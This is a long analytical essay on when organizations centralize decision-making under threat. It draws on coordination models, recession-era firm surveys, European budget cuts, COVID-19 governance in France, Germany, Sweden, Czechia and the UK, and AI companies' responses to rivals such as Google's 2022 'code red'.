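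Publishers seem to be blocking partly because of what they learned from an earlier threat. Many had built audiences on social media, only to lose them when the platforms changed their policies. "The landlord evicted us," one executive told the Tow Center, which interviewed 34 people from the news and technology industries and AI experts in 2024. But the interviews do not suggest that publishers stopped gathering information. Several executives wanted to keep talking to the AI companies to find out what was coming, and one described playing "defense and offense" at the same time.

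Publishers' changes to their websites are closer to Gilbert's routine rigidity. Zhao and Berman found no sign that large publishers used AI to produce more text. Compared with retail sites, their pages gained 68% more interactive elements and 50% more advertising and targeting technology. The share of job postings for editorial and content work rose. Publishers seem to have invested in a richer version of their existing business, selling readers' attention to advertisers, just as that attention was moving elsewhere. This could still be the right choice if chatbots cannot supply original reporting on attractive pages. The study did not examine who made these decisions or whether publishers tried other products.

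Some publishers removed their blocks on AI crawlers in 2024. They may have noticed the lost traffic and changed course, which a rigid organization would find difficult. But several dozen publishers have also signed licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with the AI search company Perplexity, which give them an obvious reason to let the crawlers in.

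## When centralization helps: coordination theory and evidence from the 2008 recession

The newspapers Gilbert studied tightened control over their websites, although a website did not need to match the printed paper. The case for central control is stronger when different units' decisions have to fit together. A central office can make them fit, but its staff usually know less about each unit than the people who work there, and the units have to wait for its decisions.

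### A model with two plants

Suppose Harrow Plastics starts using recycled material, and each of its two plants has to choose a blend. A plant's machines run best on a particular blend, its local need. But the two plants make parts for the same dashboard, and the colours won't match if the blends differ. Each plant's loss is:

(own blend − local need)² + b × (own blend − other plant's blend)²

Here b measures how much a mismatch matters compared with a poor fit to the machines. Squaring makes one large error worse than several small ones. The two needs vary independently around the same average, each with a variance of 4.

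If headquarters knows neither plant's need, its best order is the average blend for both. The parts match, but each plant expects to lose 4 from the poor fit. If waiting for the order adds a loss of 1, the total is 5. If each plant instead follows its own need, the fit is perfect, but the expected squared gap between the blends is 4 + 4 = 8, so each plant loses 8b. The two losses are equal when b is 0.625, and the central order is better when b is higher. At 0.75, for example, each plant loses 5 under the central order and 6 on its own, while at 0.5 it loses 5 under the central order and 4 on its own.

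In this model, whether more volatile local conditions favour local control depends on b. If the variance doubles to 8, headquarters loses 9 and the plants lose 16b. At a b of 0.25, the plants' advantage grows from 3 to 5. At 0.75, headquarters' advantage grows from 1 to 3, because plants that follow more volatile needs drift further apart. Dessein, Lo and Minami (2022), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, found a similar pattern among managers at a large retailer. More local volatility went with more decentralization where units had little need to coordinate, and with more centralization where they had a strong need.

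The simple model is unfair to both sides. It assumes that the plants ignore the mismatch when they choose, and that headquarters learns nothing. A plant manager who cared only about his own plant would still move part of the way towards the average blend, since a mismatch hurts him too. And a headquarters that knew both needs could choose a sensible compromise. With the delay cost included, the expected losses per plant are:

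| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters knows neither need | 5 | 5 |
| Each plant follows its own need exactly | 4 | 6 |
| Each plant allows for the mismatch, without talking to the other | 2.22 | 2.69 |
| Headquarters knows both needs | 2.33 | 2.50 |

Plants that allow for the mismatch do better than a headquarters that knows nothing about them at every value of b, even if its orders arrive instantly. Waiting for headquarters is therefore worthwhile only if it knows something about the plants, and most of what it knows comes from their managers.

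### Why a need for coordination is not enough

The business historian Alfred Chandler thought coordination required a managerial hierarchy. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, thought powerful division managers could coordinate by talking to one another. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compared the two arrangements using the same kind of loss as in the Harrow example. In their model, each of two division managers cares more about his own division than about the other. Only he knows his division's local need, and nobody can check what he says about it. The managers either report their needs to an unbiased headquarters, which decides for both divisions, or talk to each other and then decide separately.

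A manager whose plant needs an unusual blend knows that headquarters will choose one closer to the other plants' blends, so he wants to exaggerate his plant's needs. The more important it is for the blends to match, the closer together headquarters sets them and the more he wants to exaggerate. Headquarters expects this and discounts his reports, so he can convey only a rough range for what his plant needs.

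Managers also exaggerate when they talk to each other, because each wants the other to do more of the adjusting. But as coordination becomes more important, each has more reason to adjust, so exaggeration becomes less useful. A stronger need for coordination therefore makes what managers tell each other more accurate, even though it makes their reports to headquarters less accurate.

The figures below, calculated from the article's formulas, show how large these effects are when managers give their own division three-quarters of the weight and the other division one-quarter. "Information lost" is the share of the variation in local needs that the listener still can't predict.

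| b | Listener | How much the manager would like to overstate his need | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Headquarters | 25% | 6% |
| 0.75 | Other manager | 80% | 13% |
| 3 | Headquarters | 40% | 9% |
| 3 | Other manager | 59% | 11% |

Headquarters always learns more than the other manager does, because it cares about both divisions. But the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important, and eventually disappears.

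Alonso and colleagues conclude that centralization is better only if the need for coordination and managers' bias toward their own divisions are both large. If managers put less than 17/28 of the weight on their own division's profit, decentralization is better no matter how important coordination is. At that limit, a manager values a dollar of his own division's profit as much as about $1.55 of the other division's, which is a fairly strong bias.

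The centre's advantage, where it exists, can also be small. If Harrow's plant managers cared only about their own plants and b were 0.75, the formulas give an expected loss per plant of 1.73 if headquarters decides and 1.87 if the two managers decide, before counting any loss from delay. A loss from delay of more than about 0.14 would outweigh the benefit of centralizing, and the example above assumed a loss of 1.

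These results assume two equal divisions that decide at the same time. If one division can move first, it can choose what suits it and leave the other to adjust. Centralization then performs better at any given level of bias once coordination is important enough, although decentralization still performs better if the bias is small enough. The model also assumes that headquarters can read any number of reports, which favours centralization and is generous for a crisis.

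Alonso and colleagues' evidence from real firms is informal. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company as a whole earned. Sloan later set up committees where divisions could exchange ideas, and the company adopted a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to overall profit. He thought the bonus plan was almost as important as the committees in making decentralization work. In the early 1990s, BP's exploration division split itself into almost 50 semi-autonomous units, whose leaders at first concentrated on their own results. BP responded by creating peer groups and basing promotions partly on help given to other units. Both companies are well-known successes, so they show that decentralized coordination can work, but not how often.

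A crisis may affect managers' bias toward their own units more than it affects the need for coordination. Harrow's plant managers might cooperate in a good year, but if one of the plants has to close, each will care much more about his own. By this reasoning, a threat can strengthen the case for central control even if the plants depend on each other no more than before.

### Firms in the Great Recession

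DuPont's managers argued over whether to centralize during the depression of 1920–21. The company was losing money on every product except explosives, and its centralized structure was poorly suited to newer consumer products such as paint. One senior manager, Frederik Pickard, wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis. Another, Fletcher Brown, wanted to decentralize so that each business could adapt to its own conditions. Brown won in September 1921, after months of debate, and DuPont later recovered its position. General Motors also reorganized because of the depression, but it did so to integrate and coordinate its divisions better.

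Aghion and colleagues retell the story from Chandler's history, calling Pickard's position the centralist view and Brown's the localist view. In their model, a plant manager knows more than headquarters but may prefer decisions that reduce profits. Headquarters can try to detect a bad decision from early results and correct it. A recession makes the manager's bad decisions more costly, which favours central control, but it also makes results harder to interpret, which favours local control.

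Suppose a good product decision earns a plant $2 million more than a bad one, and luck raises or lowers the plant's results by up to $2 million, with every amount in that range equally likely. Half the time, headquarters can then tell from the results which decision the manager made. If luck can move the results by up to $10 million, headquarters can tell only a tenth of the time. Suppose also that the manager prefers the wrong decision half the time, that a wrong decision ultimately costs the firm $4 million, and that monitoring costs $0.5 million. In calm conditions, with the narrower range of luck, central control gains 0.5 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $1 million, which is more than monitoring costs. In a recession that widens the range to $10 million and doubles the damage to $8 million, it gains only 0.1 × 0.5 × $8 million, or $0.4 million, which is less than monitoring costs.

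Aghion and colleagues used two surveys to find out which effect was stronger in 2008. The first measured the autonomy of plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten rich countries in 2006, using the same spending limit and three questions about influence as Bloom et al. Its main comparison covered 1,330 firms. The second, run with the US Census Bureau, covered about 8,800 American plants and included questions about who decided on prices and large pay rises. For each firm, the researchers then checked whether exports from its industry and country had fallen between 2006–07 and 2008–09.

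In the industries where exports fell, sales at decentralized firms shrank by 8.2% a year and sales at centralized firms by 11.8%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. At those rates, a firm that started with $100 million in sales would have about $77 million after three years if it was decentralized and $69 million if it was centralized. Where exports had not fallen, the two kinds of firm did about equally well. Among the American plants, the difference in industries where exports fell was 3.5 points.

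In the American survey, managers recalled in 2010 how much authority they had had in 2005. Those whose plants had come through the recession well might have overestimated their earlier freedom. The international survey did not rely on such recall and gave almost the same result, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the finding.

The evidence counts against the more serious possibility that decentralized firms were simply better run. They had not grown faster before the recession, and the result also held among plants belonging to the same company. The advantage was also temporary, appearing in 2008 and disappearing after about five years. In the hardest-hit American industries, centralized plants were recovering faster by 2012.

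The best evidence that decentralization helped because of local information comes from product churn, the rate at which plants add and drop products. Local knowledge should be most valuable when churn is high, because plants have to judge what customers now want. Decentralization protected plants in industries where a bad shock came with more churn, but made no significant difference where churn had not risen. A measure of turbulence based on share prices gave similar results. Aghion and colleagues also considered whether fear of bankruptcy had made local managers more loyal to headquarters, or whether coordination had become less important, but these explanations fitted the data less well.

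Organizations change their structure slowly, but in this study the firms hit by large shocks appeared more likely to decentralize afterwards. That counts against the threat-rigidity hypothesis that threatened firms centralize, at least for formal and informal authority over plants. Firms may still have centralized temporarily in the first months of the recession, which surveys years apart would miss.

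In a 2017 version of the article, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in how firms were organized explained about 15% of the variation in economic growth between countries after the crisis. This claim is much bolder than those based on comparing firms, because it extends results from manufacturing to whole economies.

### Sharing out painful cuts

The surveys behind the localist result asked who decided on matters such as investment, hiring and new products. Sharing out cuts is a different kind of decision. If a government needs to save €100 million and asks ten agencies to volunteer, each agency can hope that the other nine will make the cuts. This situation meets both conditions that Alonso and colleagues identify, because everyone has a strong reason to favour their own unit and the savings have to add up to a fixed total. Local managers in firms may likewise resist laying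 off their own staff or closing their own projects, as the centralist view holds.

European governments centralized their budget cutting after 2008. Savi (2015), in *The Impact of Fiscal Crises on Public Administration*, reports that finance ministries and cabinets gained power in all the countries studied. Estonia's government passed three negative budgets in two years and tied one of them to a vote of confidence to skip the usual lengthy procedure. Its finance ministry began arranging cuts directly inside other ministries, which was not normally its job.

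In *The Impact of Fiscal Crisis on Decision-Making Processes in European Governments*, Raudla, Douglas and colleagues (2015) found that this kind of centralization spreads. They used a survey of public-sector executives in 17 European countries, which had 6,901 valid responses according to Savi, one of the co-authors. Where governments had centralized one element of decision-making, other elements were more centralized too, a pattern they call a centralization cascade. A cascade might start when the finance ministry caps an agency's spending. The agency's head then has to approve every new appointment to stay under the cap, so a unit manager who used to hire her own staff now needs permission.

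Organizations with many goals, and those that faced clear penalties for missing them, centralized more. Those with more committed staff centralized less. But the survey recorded executives' perceptions, and executives who felt that power had moved upwards may have said so in every answer. It is also hard to tell from their answers which change came first. Even if the cascade shows that governments centralized, it doesn't show whether centralizing helped them.

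The Estonian cuts suggest that central control can overlook differences between agencies. At first, governments mostly cut every agency by the same percentage, which is quick, seems fair and requires no information about the agencies, much like ordering the average blend for both of Harrow's plants. Estonia's Labour Inspectorate had to make the same cut in running costs as the Social Insurance Board, although labour disputes had risen by 40% and the Board's workload had hardly changed. In Latvia, agencies that had eliminated waste before the crisis suffered more than those that had not. As the need for savings grew, governments moved towards targeted cuts, which use more information but cause more conflict.

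An equal cut lets the centre set a total that the agencies would never agree on, but still leaves each agency to decide what to give up, because the centre doesn't know the details. Savi found that some Estonian managers saw this approach as a sign of trust in their professionalism, while others called it an "axe method".

Some of this centralization outlasted the emergency. Bur, Keel and Raudla (2020) found that the experience of the crisis, together with new European Union rules, had made budgeting more centralized in Portugal, Austria and Finland.

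In *The Global Crisis and Intergovernmental Relations*, De Mello and Jalles (2018) studied a large set of countries from 1990 to 2015 and found that regional and local governments' shares of public spending and revenue rose after the crisis. Much of this was stimulus money that the centre provided and local governments spent, so it may not have given them more say. But rising public debt was associated with greater regional authority over policy. De Mello and Jalles suggest that national governments needed the regions' cooperation to reduce the debt, and that the regions bargained for more power in return. Finance ministries could therefore gain power over other ministries while the national government lost some to the regions.

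### Carrying out a change in US cities

Central control might also help an organization carry out decisions. *Not Too Much, Not Too Little* (2022) tested this with a national survey of midsized and large US city governments. Its scale of centralization runs from cities where the chief executive makes all the major decisions to cities where all employees take part in them. In between are cities that involve department heads and cities that consult employees about decisions affecting their own work. The survey covered four kinds of change: reorganization, contracting out services, adopting technology and using performance information.

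Moderate degrees of centralization or participation mattered more for implementation than the extremes, and the better choice depended on the change. In a summary for ICMA, an association of local government managers, Hala Altamimi explains that reorganization goes better with moderate centralization. Merging two departments threatens people's jobs and provokes resistance, and department heads can settle disputes and pass on information the chief executive would otherwise miss. Less disruptive changes, such as a new computer system, benefit from moderate employee participation, because the system's users have reason to want it to work.

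This fits the evidence on cuts, since reorganization also leaves some people worse off. However, the study is about whether cities implemented changes, and a city can efficiently carry out a reorganization that makes its services worse. Altamimi applies the findings to crises, but the survey covered city governments in general, and a manager with two days to act may not have time to involve department heads.

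### The conditions

The models and the evidence suggest that centralizing a decision helps when most of the following are true:

1. A mismatch between units costs more than a poor fit with local conditions.
2. The people running the units have strong reasons to favour their own, or one of them has to lose. Otherwise they can usually coordinate about as well by talking to each other, even if coordination is vital.
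3. The centre already has most of the relevant information, or can get it without relying on reports from people who want to influence the decision.
4. Waiting for the centre costs less than the improvement is worth.
5. The centre has few enough decisions to make that it can give this one proper attention, since a centre that takes on too many can end up with less control.

Nobody has tested the whole list, and the first two conditions rest mainly on theory. A crisis also strengthens the case for each side. Fear of closure makes managers more protective of their own units, which favours deciding centrally. But turbulence makes the centre's information go out of date faster, and urgency makes delay more harmful, which both favour leaving decisions to the units. The balance will differ between decisions, even within the same organization at the same time.

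At Harrow, the chief executive should probably decide whether to close a plant, because neither plant manager will volunteer his own and she can compare their costs from the accounts. She should also set the price offered to the carmaker, since two plants quoting different prices would undercut each other. Trials with recycled plastic are better left to the plants, where people can see how the material behaves in the machines, at least until the two plants have to agree on a blend. The new $5,000 spending limit is the hardest to justify. Replacing a worn pump at one plant hardly affects the other, the plant manager knows more about the pump than she does, and production may stop while he waits for her signature. If she needs to save cash, she could give each plant a smaller budget and let its manager decide how to spend it.

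## Who decided during COVID-19, and what it changed

COVID-19 reached most countries within a few months, so researchers could compare many governments' responses to the same danger. In the spring of 2020, many of them centralized authority. Power moved from regions and cities to the national government, and within national governments from ministers and agencies to the head of government and a few advisers.

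*Centralizing and decentralizing governance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Greer, Rozenblum and colleagues, 2022) tracks shifts of authority in both directions. It treats centralization as a claim to authority, whether or not the claim succeeds, because a leader can announce that he is in charge without having the legal powers or influence to make it true. In an American example from a Hoover Institution chapter on federalism, the president held daily news conferences for a while, but state governments ordered most of the lockdowns, and local governments controlled the police, schools and hospitals.

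### France, Germany and Sweden

France concentrated decisions in the national government and, within it, in the president and prime minister. *Tracing divergence in crisis governance* (Kuhlmann, Hellström and colleagues, 2021) compared France with Germany and Sweden and found that the French central government reacted hierarchically, with tough containment measures. The health ministry led at first, but according to Greer and colleagues, the prime minister and President Macron took over in February 2020. They made most strategic decisions in a "Defence council". Macron picked its expert members, and its discussions were secret. A law of 23 March let the government rule by decree for several months. The lockdown applied nationwide, even where the virus was hardly circulating.

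Local officials resented this, and the city of Marseille considered setting up its own scientific committee. In July a new prime minister, Jean Castex, promised to give local officials more attention, and regional health agencies took on more of the testing and contact tracing. Infections then rose, and in late October the government took back control and ordered a second national lockdown.

In Germany the 16 states normally carry out infection control. They closed schools within days of each other in March 2020 and then agreed on common rules with Chancellor Merkel. From May each state reopened at its own pace, and in the autumn they negotiated joint restrictions again. Automatic curfews and closures came only in April 2021, when a federal law, the "emergency brake", imposed them wherever infections passed a set level. Greer and colleagues found that even before that law, Germany was the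 only country still centralizing significantly across several policy areas late in the pandemic.

Sweden moved even more slowly. Its ministers may not tell an agency how to decide a particular case, and the Public Health Agency led the early response, mostly by issuing recommendations. The government limited public gatherings to 50 people in March 2020 and to eight in November. In January 2021 a temporary law gave the government power to restrict shops, gyms and other businesses.

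In April 2020, one of the three countries had centralized authority, one was negotiating and one had hardly changed. A year later, the national government had unusual powers in all three. Existing institutions seem to have affected when and how power shifted more than whether it did.

Institutions do not explain everything, though. *Between lockdown and calm down* compares Norway and Sweden, which had nearly identical systems of government and at first faced similar infection threats, but Norway imposed much stricter measures.

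### Credit in spring, blame in autumn

Greer and colleagues explain much of this back-and-forth by what politicians stood to gain. In the spring, voters rewarded decisive action, so heads of government took the lead. By the autumn, people were tired of restrictions and alarmed by rising deaths, and whoever was in charge could expect blame for both. Leaders then had reason to delay decisions and make others responsible for them.

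To test this, they coded a year of government measures from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' database, then studied Austria, Czechia and France in detail. They found considerable centralization of both kinds in the first wave and much less in the second. Part of that drop is an artefact, because many leaders still held the powers they had taken in the spring and did not need to take them again.

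The Czech case is the most persuasive. In March 2020, Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's government took over from a network of 14 regional public health offices. In an April survey, 76% of respondents considered its measures adequate. In July, officials and politicians in Northern Moravia accused the health minister of making the regional office impose unpopular restrictions without overtly ordering it to. The restrictions disrupted a large music festival, and protesters blamed the regional officers. A ministry may have good practical reasons to let a region decide, but they don't explain why it would hide its own part in the decision.

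In February 2021, when opposition parties refused to extend the state of emergency, the Czech government tried to make the regional governors responsible, most of whom belonged to opposition parties. The governors instead asked the government to declare a new emergency, and it did so unconstitutionally. By then 76% of Czechs were dissatisfied with how the government was handling the pandemic.

Austria's motive for involving other groups is less certain. The chancellor and a few ministers had announced the first lockdown themselves, but they included the states and employers' and workers' organizations when they announced the second. That spread the blame, but it may also have made people more willing to comply. A government may also decentralize because central control has stopped working. Health managers and policymakers interviewed for *Exploring the health system response to the COVID-19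 pandemic in Cochabamba, Bolivia* described strict, centrally run quarantines that worked at first, then failed to stop the virus and gradually gave way to a more decentralized approach.

Some leaders also took control when they could expect little credit for it. Macron did so in October 2020, and in December Babiš made himself national coordinator for vaccination, a job that could easily go badly. Greer and colleagues also partly attribute Germany's late centralization to blame for a bad winter and a slow vaccination campaign. But if blame can make leaders either take power or give it away, the theory has to specify in advance which they will do.

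Leaders cannot fully control who gets the blame. *Political alignment, centralisation, and the sense of government unpreparedness* compares residents' satisfaction with their mayors and councils before the pandemic and during the first wave, when the national government had taken over most decisions. The lockdown lowered satisfaction by an estimated 7% in municipalities politically aligned with the national government, using the change in other municipalities as the baseline. A national leader who takes charge may therefore make residents less satisfied with the leader's local allies, even though those allies no longer make the decisions.

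The credit-and-blame account also fits badly with threat-rigidity. If Greer and colleagues are right, leaders took control when they saw a chance to win credit and gave it up when they felt that blame threatened their careers, which is the reverse of what the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts. Leaders may still have centralized in March 2020 because they were afraid of the virus. Both fear and the hope of credit would have led them to centralize that month, so we cannot tell the two motives apart from the timing alone.

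### Who decided in the United Kingdom

Inquiries can reveal more about motives and meetings than a database of measures can. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025) used minutes, private messages and testimony to reconstruct how the UK's four governments reached their decisions.

In January and February 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meetings of COBR, the UK government's emergency committee. Prime Minister Boris Johnson took the chair in early March, although Hallett thinks he should have done so by 18 February. On 16 March the government set up four groups of ministers to share the work. Their responsibilities overlapped, and Hancock chaired the group meant to scrutinize his own department. Johnson said the groups were an attempt to delegate, but that so many decisions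 were difficult and sensitive that they ended up with him.

While Johnson was ill in April, his deputy Dominic Raab formed a "Quad" with Hancock, Rishi Sunak and Michael Gove. The Quad worked out how to ease the first lockdown. From late May, two smaller Cabinet committees took over, one for strategy and one for operations, supported by a central taskforce of officials.

The full Cabinet was usually the last to be involved. COBR decided on the first lockdown, and the Cabinet did not discuss it until after the public announcement. Ministers had one day to approve the plan for reopening. They heard about the second lockdown a few hours before the public did, when the media were already discussing it. Johnson and Sunak both told the Inquiry that the Cabinet took the key decisions, which is true in the sense that it approved many of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it kept its formal authority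 but lost much of its real authority.

Some control may also have moved to people ranking below the ministers. Hancock testified that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings told a morning meeting that decisions did not need to go to the prime minister. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, complained at the time that Cummings was keeping things from Johnson. If they were right, control constricted without moving up the hierarchy.

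Hallett identifies two problems with leaving the Cabinet out. First, advisers who knew little about government could turn an idea into law with hardly any scrutiny. MacNamara spent time stopping bad proposals, including one to reopen schools under different conditions, as an experiment, without telling people why. Second, the small groups had a narrow view. Few women spoke at the main meetings, and MacNamara said that officials gave little thought to how lockdowns would affect domestic abuse. Johnson accepted that too many meetings were "too male dominated" but denied that the government had ignored the effects on women.

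Hallett thinks that a more active Cabinet might have made decisions easier for Johnson and led to earlier action. It might also have argued for waiting another week. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland offer some evidence on this, because they set their own health policy and organized their decisions differently. The table combines Hallett's findings with those in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

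| Government | Who decided | Response in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | The prime minister and small groups | Announced a lockdown six weeks after scientists first advised restrictions |
| Scotland | The first minister and a small group | Quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Began a two-week lockdown 18 days after receiving advice to do more |
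| Northern Ireland | Largely independent departments and a divided Executive | Introduced four weeks of restrictions when the advice was six |

Scotland and England both concentrated decisions among a few people, but Scotland acted quickly that autumn and England did not. First Minister Nicola Sturgeon met ministers and advisers in "Gold Command" meetings, usually the day before the Scottish Cabinet met, and nobody kept formal minutes. Hallett criticizes this arrangement for reducing transparency and the range of views, but it does not seem to have slowed the government down. In Wales, the first minister had to settle a disagreement himself only twice in the whole pandemic, yet the government acted later than its advisers wanted.

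A small group decides quickly only if its leader can make up his mind. Several of Johnson's officials said he repeatedly changed direction, and in August 2020 Simon Case, then the senior official at Downing Street, complained that the strategy changed every day. Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary until that September, said he used formal meetings to force a decision and make the government keep to it. In this case, formal committees may have saved time, despite their reputation for delay.

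Northern Ireland had too little central authority. The first minister and deputy first minister lead the government jointly, but each minister ran a department with considerable independence and did not have to take orders from them. The two leaders sometimes learned what the health department was doing from the news. When the government needed staff for an emergency hub, only 2 of 85 trained civil servants volunteered, and even the head of the civil service could not make anyone join. This resembles the bureau-politics that 't Hart and colleagues described in 1993. Hallett therefore recommends considering stronger emergency powers for the two leaders, whereas for London she recommends a larger role for the Cabinet.

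According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, modelling shows that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. This figure does not measure the harm done by centralization, because all four governments were late that month, including the Welsh government, which consulted its whole Cabinet. The Inquiry also found that the three devolved governments had relied too much on the UK government to lead.

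### Testing the three parts of threat-rigidity

Constriction of control fits the British evidence best, but a proper test would require data on how often the Cabinet itself made decisions in 2019, since prime ministers were settling matters with a few colleagues long before the pandemic.

The evidence on restriction of information is mixed. Ministers received far more scientific advice than usual, mainly from SAGE, a group of experts convened for emergencies. But much of it reached them through two people, chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, who agreed the vast majority of the time. They also joined small meetings where Johnson discussed decisions before the formal committees met. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality. It also recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly and including representatives of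 the devolved governments, which should bring in more people who might disagree.

A bigger problem was that ministers had not told the scientists what they wanted to achieve. After the first lockdown, the UK government aimed to keep R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1 so that infections would fall. Angela McLean, who helped lead the government's epidemic modelling group, called this half a strategy because it set no limit on the number of infections. A country with 1,000 infections a day and one with 50,000 could both meet the target, but the second would have much less time to react if R rose again.

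Ministers also adopted a rule that narrowed the information they used. On 26 March 2020 they made a digital dashboard the "single source of truth" for meetings with the prime minister and agreed to discuss only data that appeared on it. Analysts checked the figures and showed how confident they were in them, which made it harder to pick numbers to suit an argument. But Hallett found that ministers sometimes overlooked harms that were hard to count, such as the effect on children of missing school. This resembles the narrowing of attention that Easterbrook described, although a dashboard can have that effect without anyone being frightened. The dashboard came to include a wider range of data as the pandemic went on.

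Some of the worst information problems came before leaders felt much threat. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that Hancock gave Downing Street a false impression of his department's ability to cope, and that the department's top official failed to correct it. Many people also believed the UK was well prepared. In the 1981 model, threat restricts information, but here poor information helped delay recognition of the threat.

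Reliance on well-learned responses has the least support, though there are some signs of it. The TUC's *Crisis response learnings from the Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (2026), a summary by Britain's main trade union federation, lists too much reliance on single scenarios among the flaws the Inquiry found in earlier planning. The government also began with COBR, which suits short emergencies, and put one department in charge of a problem that affected every department.

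But a national lockdown was not a familiar response, and a prime minister who changes strategy from day to day is not being rigid. One familiar response also worked well. In May the government replaced four groups with two more effective committees, copying an arrangement it had used for leaving the European Union. It is harder to explain why the UK government acted late again in the autumn, when it knew much more about the virus. By the spring of 2021 all four governments had changed their approach, and they delayed reopening when the Delta variant appeared.

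### Whether centralized countries did better

Simple comparisons between countries do not show that either centralized or decentralized government worked better. In the first year, the virus hit federations such as the United States, Belgium and Brazil hard, as well as more centralized states such as the United Kingdom and Chile. Results also changed a great deal within countries. Czechia kept the same constitution and prime minister throughout 2020, but according to Greer and colleagues, it went from some of the lowest numbers of cases and deaths per person in Europe that spring to the highest weekly numbers in the world in November and December.

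Differences in when the virus began spreading make such comparisons unreliable. Suppose two countries of equal size lock down on the same day, but the virus started spreading two weeks earlier in one of them. If infections double every three and a half days, that country has 16 times as many as the other when the lockdown begins. If it is also the more centralized of the two, a researcher comparing only deaths will blame centralization for what was mostly bad luck. The country hit later can also learn from the first one's mistakes.

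A country with few international travellers may get the virus later, and crowded cities help it spread. State capacity can help or hinder the response. Good hospitals and trained contact tracers save lives, but a government that trusts its own preparations may wait too long, as the British case suggests. A government with weak hospitals could lock down early because it knows it cannot cope with a large outbreak.

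People who trust their government may follow recommendations, so it has less need to give orders. A study by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine linked trust in Germany, Sweden and the UK to existing governing structures, the role of academics, crisis experience and how officials communicated uncertainty. Trust also depends on how the crisis is going. In Austria it reached 59% in the summer of 2020, the highest in years, and fell in the second wave. A statistical model that treats trust as a fixed national trait would not capture such changes.

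Bad outbreaks can also cause centralization. Germany centralized partly because its winter outbreak was worse than its spring one, so a researcher who compared central powers with deaths at the end of that winter might wrongly conclude that central control had caused the deaths. Comparing how several regions of one country handled the same decision would be more informative. The four British governments allow something close to this comparison, but four is a small sample, and their epidemics differed too.

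Slightly more evidence exists on coordination, and it suggests that political relations matter at least as much as the formal division of powers. *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis* found that cooperation between Germany's federal government and its states held up during the pandemic because legal responsibilities were clear and the two levels were used to working together. In Italy, where the law was less clear about who ran health care, the pandemic worsened existing conflicts between the national government and the regions and led to uneven measures across the country. Bayrali makes a similar argument in *When blame is shared, governments act*, that federal systems falter when their levels of government have conflicting political incentives. Even with formal control of every hospital, a national government could still depend on regional politicians who would benefit if it failed.

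### What lasted

Most of the emergency powers ended. Germany's emergency brake expired in June 2021, Sweden repealed its pandemic law in the spring of 2022, and France ended its special COVID-19 regime that summer. The last UK restrictions ended in May 2022, and the government closed the two Cabinet committees in September.

The new influence of local governments was also often slight. During consultations in France in the summer of 2020, campaigners asked for local officials to have a stronger role in the regional health agencies, but they did not get it.

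After the pandemic, governments mainly kept the means to run the next crisis from the centre. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had updated its crisis manual, the Amber Book, to include principles for setting up a taskforce (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Inquiry had recommended that the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, rather than a single department, should lead in emergencies that affect the whole country. The European Union, which had bought vaccines jointly for its members, set up a permanent health-emergency authority in 2021. These changes give leaders few new legal powers but make central control quicker to set up. A future prime minister may need only a few days to put committees and a taskforce in place, which took two months of improvising in 2020.

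## AI developers under competitive and security threat

An AI developer may fear that a rival will release a better model, that someone will leak its methods, or that one of its own models will do something dangerous. The research on threat-rigidity covers newspapers, shipbuilders, hospitals and laboratory teams, so applying it to AI developers means extrapolating from other settings. The evidence about the companies comes mostly from journalists, former employees and documents the companies agreed to publish.

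### Four predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people know what is going on | Staff lose access to models, results or plans after the threat appears | Access stays as wide as before, or leaders consult more staff and outsiders |
| Decisions move to a few leaders | Executives settle matters that teams used to settle | Teams keep control of their own budgets and release dates |
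| More money goes to familiar methods | The main method's share of computing power rises | The share for unfamiliar methods holds steady or rises |
| The company tests fewer alternatives | It ends or starves competing lines of research | As many approaches as before get enough resources for a fair test |

Each prediction is about a change, so a company that has always been secretive or run by its founders doesn't support any of them.

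The response should also depend on the type of threat. A rival's better model is an external threat, and Staw and colleagues predicted that people who expect to overcome such a threat will unite behind their leader. A dangerous model is the company's own failing, which should produce dissent and looser control. Fear of a leak gives managers a practical reason to tell their staff less, even if nobody feels stressed. Asija and Ringov's study of manufacturers suggests that this fear could also make research less dynamic.

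### Code reds at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that chief executive Sundar Pichai joined a series of strategy meetings and upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to new AI products. According to The Decoder, every Google service with more than a billion users had to adopt generative AI within months. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders for help.

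This fits the prediction that decisions move to a few leaders, but it fits the prediction about familiar methods less well. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. Google assigned staff to work on chatbots anyway, much as the threatened newspapers Gilbert studied invested in websites. But it had invented the underlying technology and already had a chatbot, so only the product was unfamiliar.

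Moving Trust and Safety staff into product teams may have meant that Google's leaders heard less about possible harms, because people building a product have a stake in releasing it. The move may also have given those teams more knowledge of the harms.

In 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis. The merger left Google with one fewer lab that could try a different approach. Google still caught up, and in late 2025 its Gemini 3 model outperformed OpenAI's on a closely watched leaderboard.

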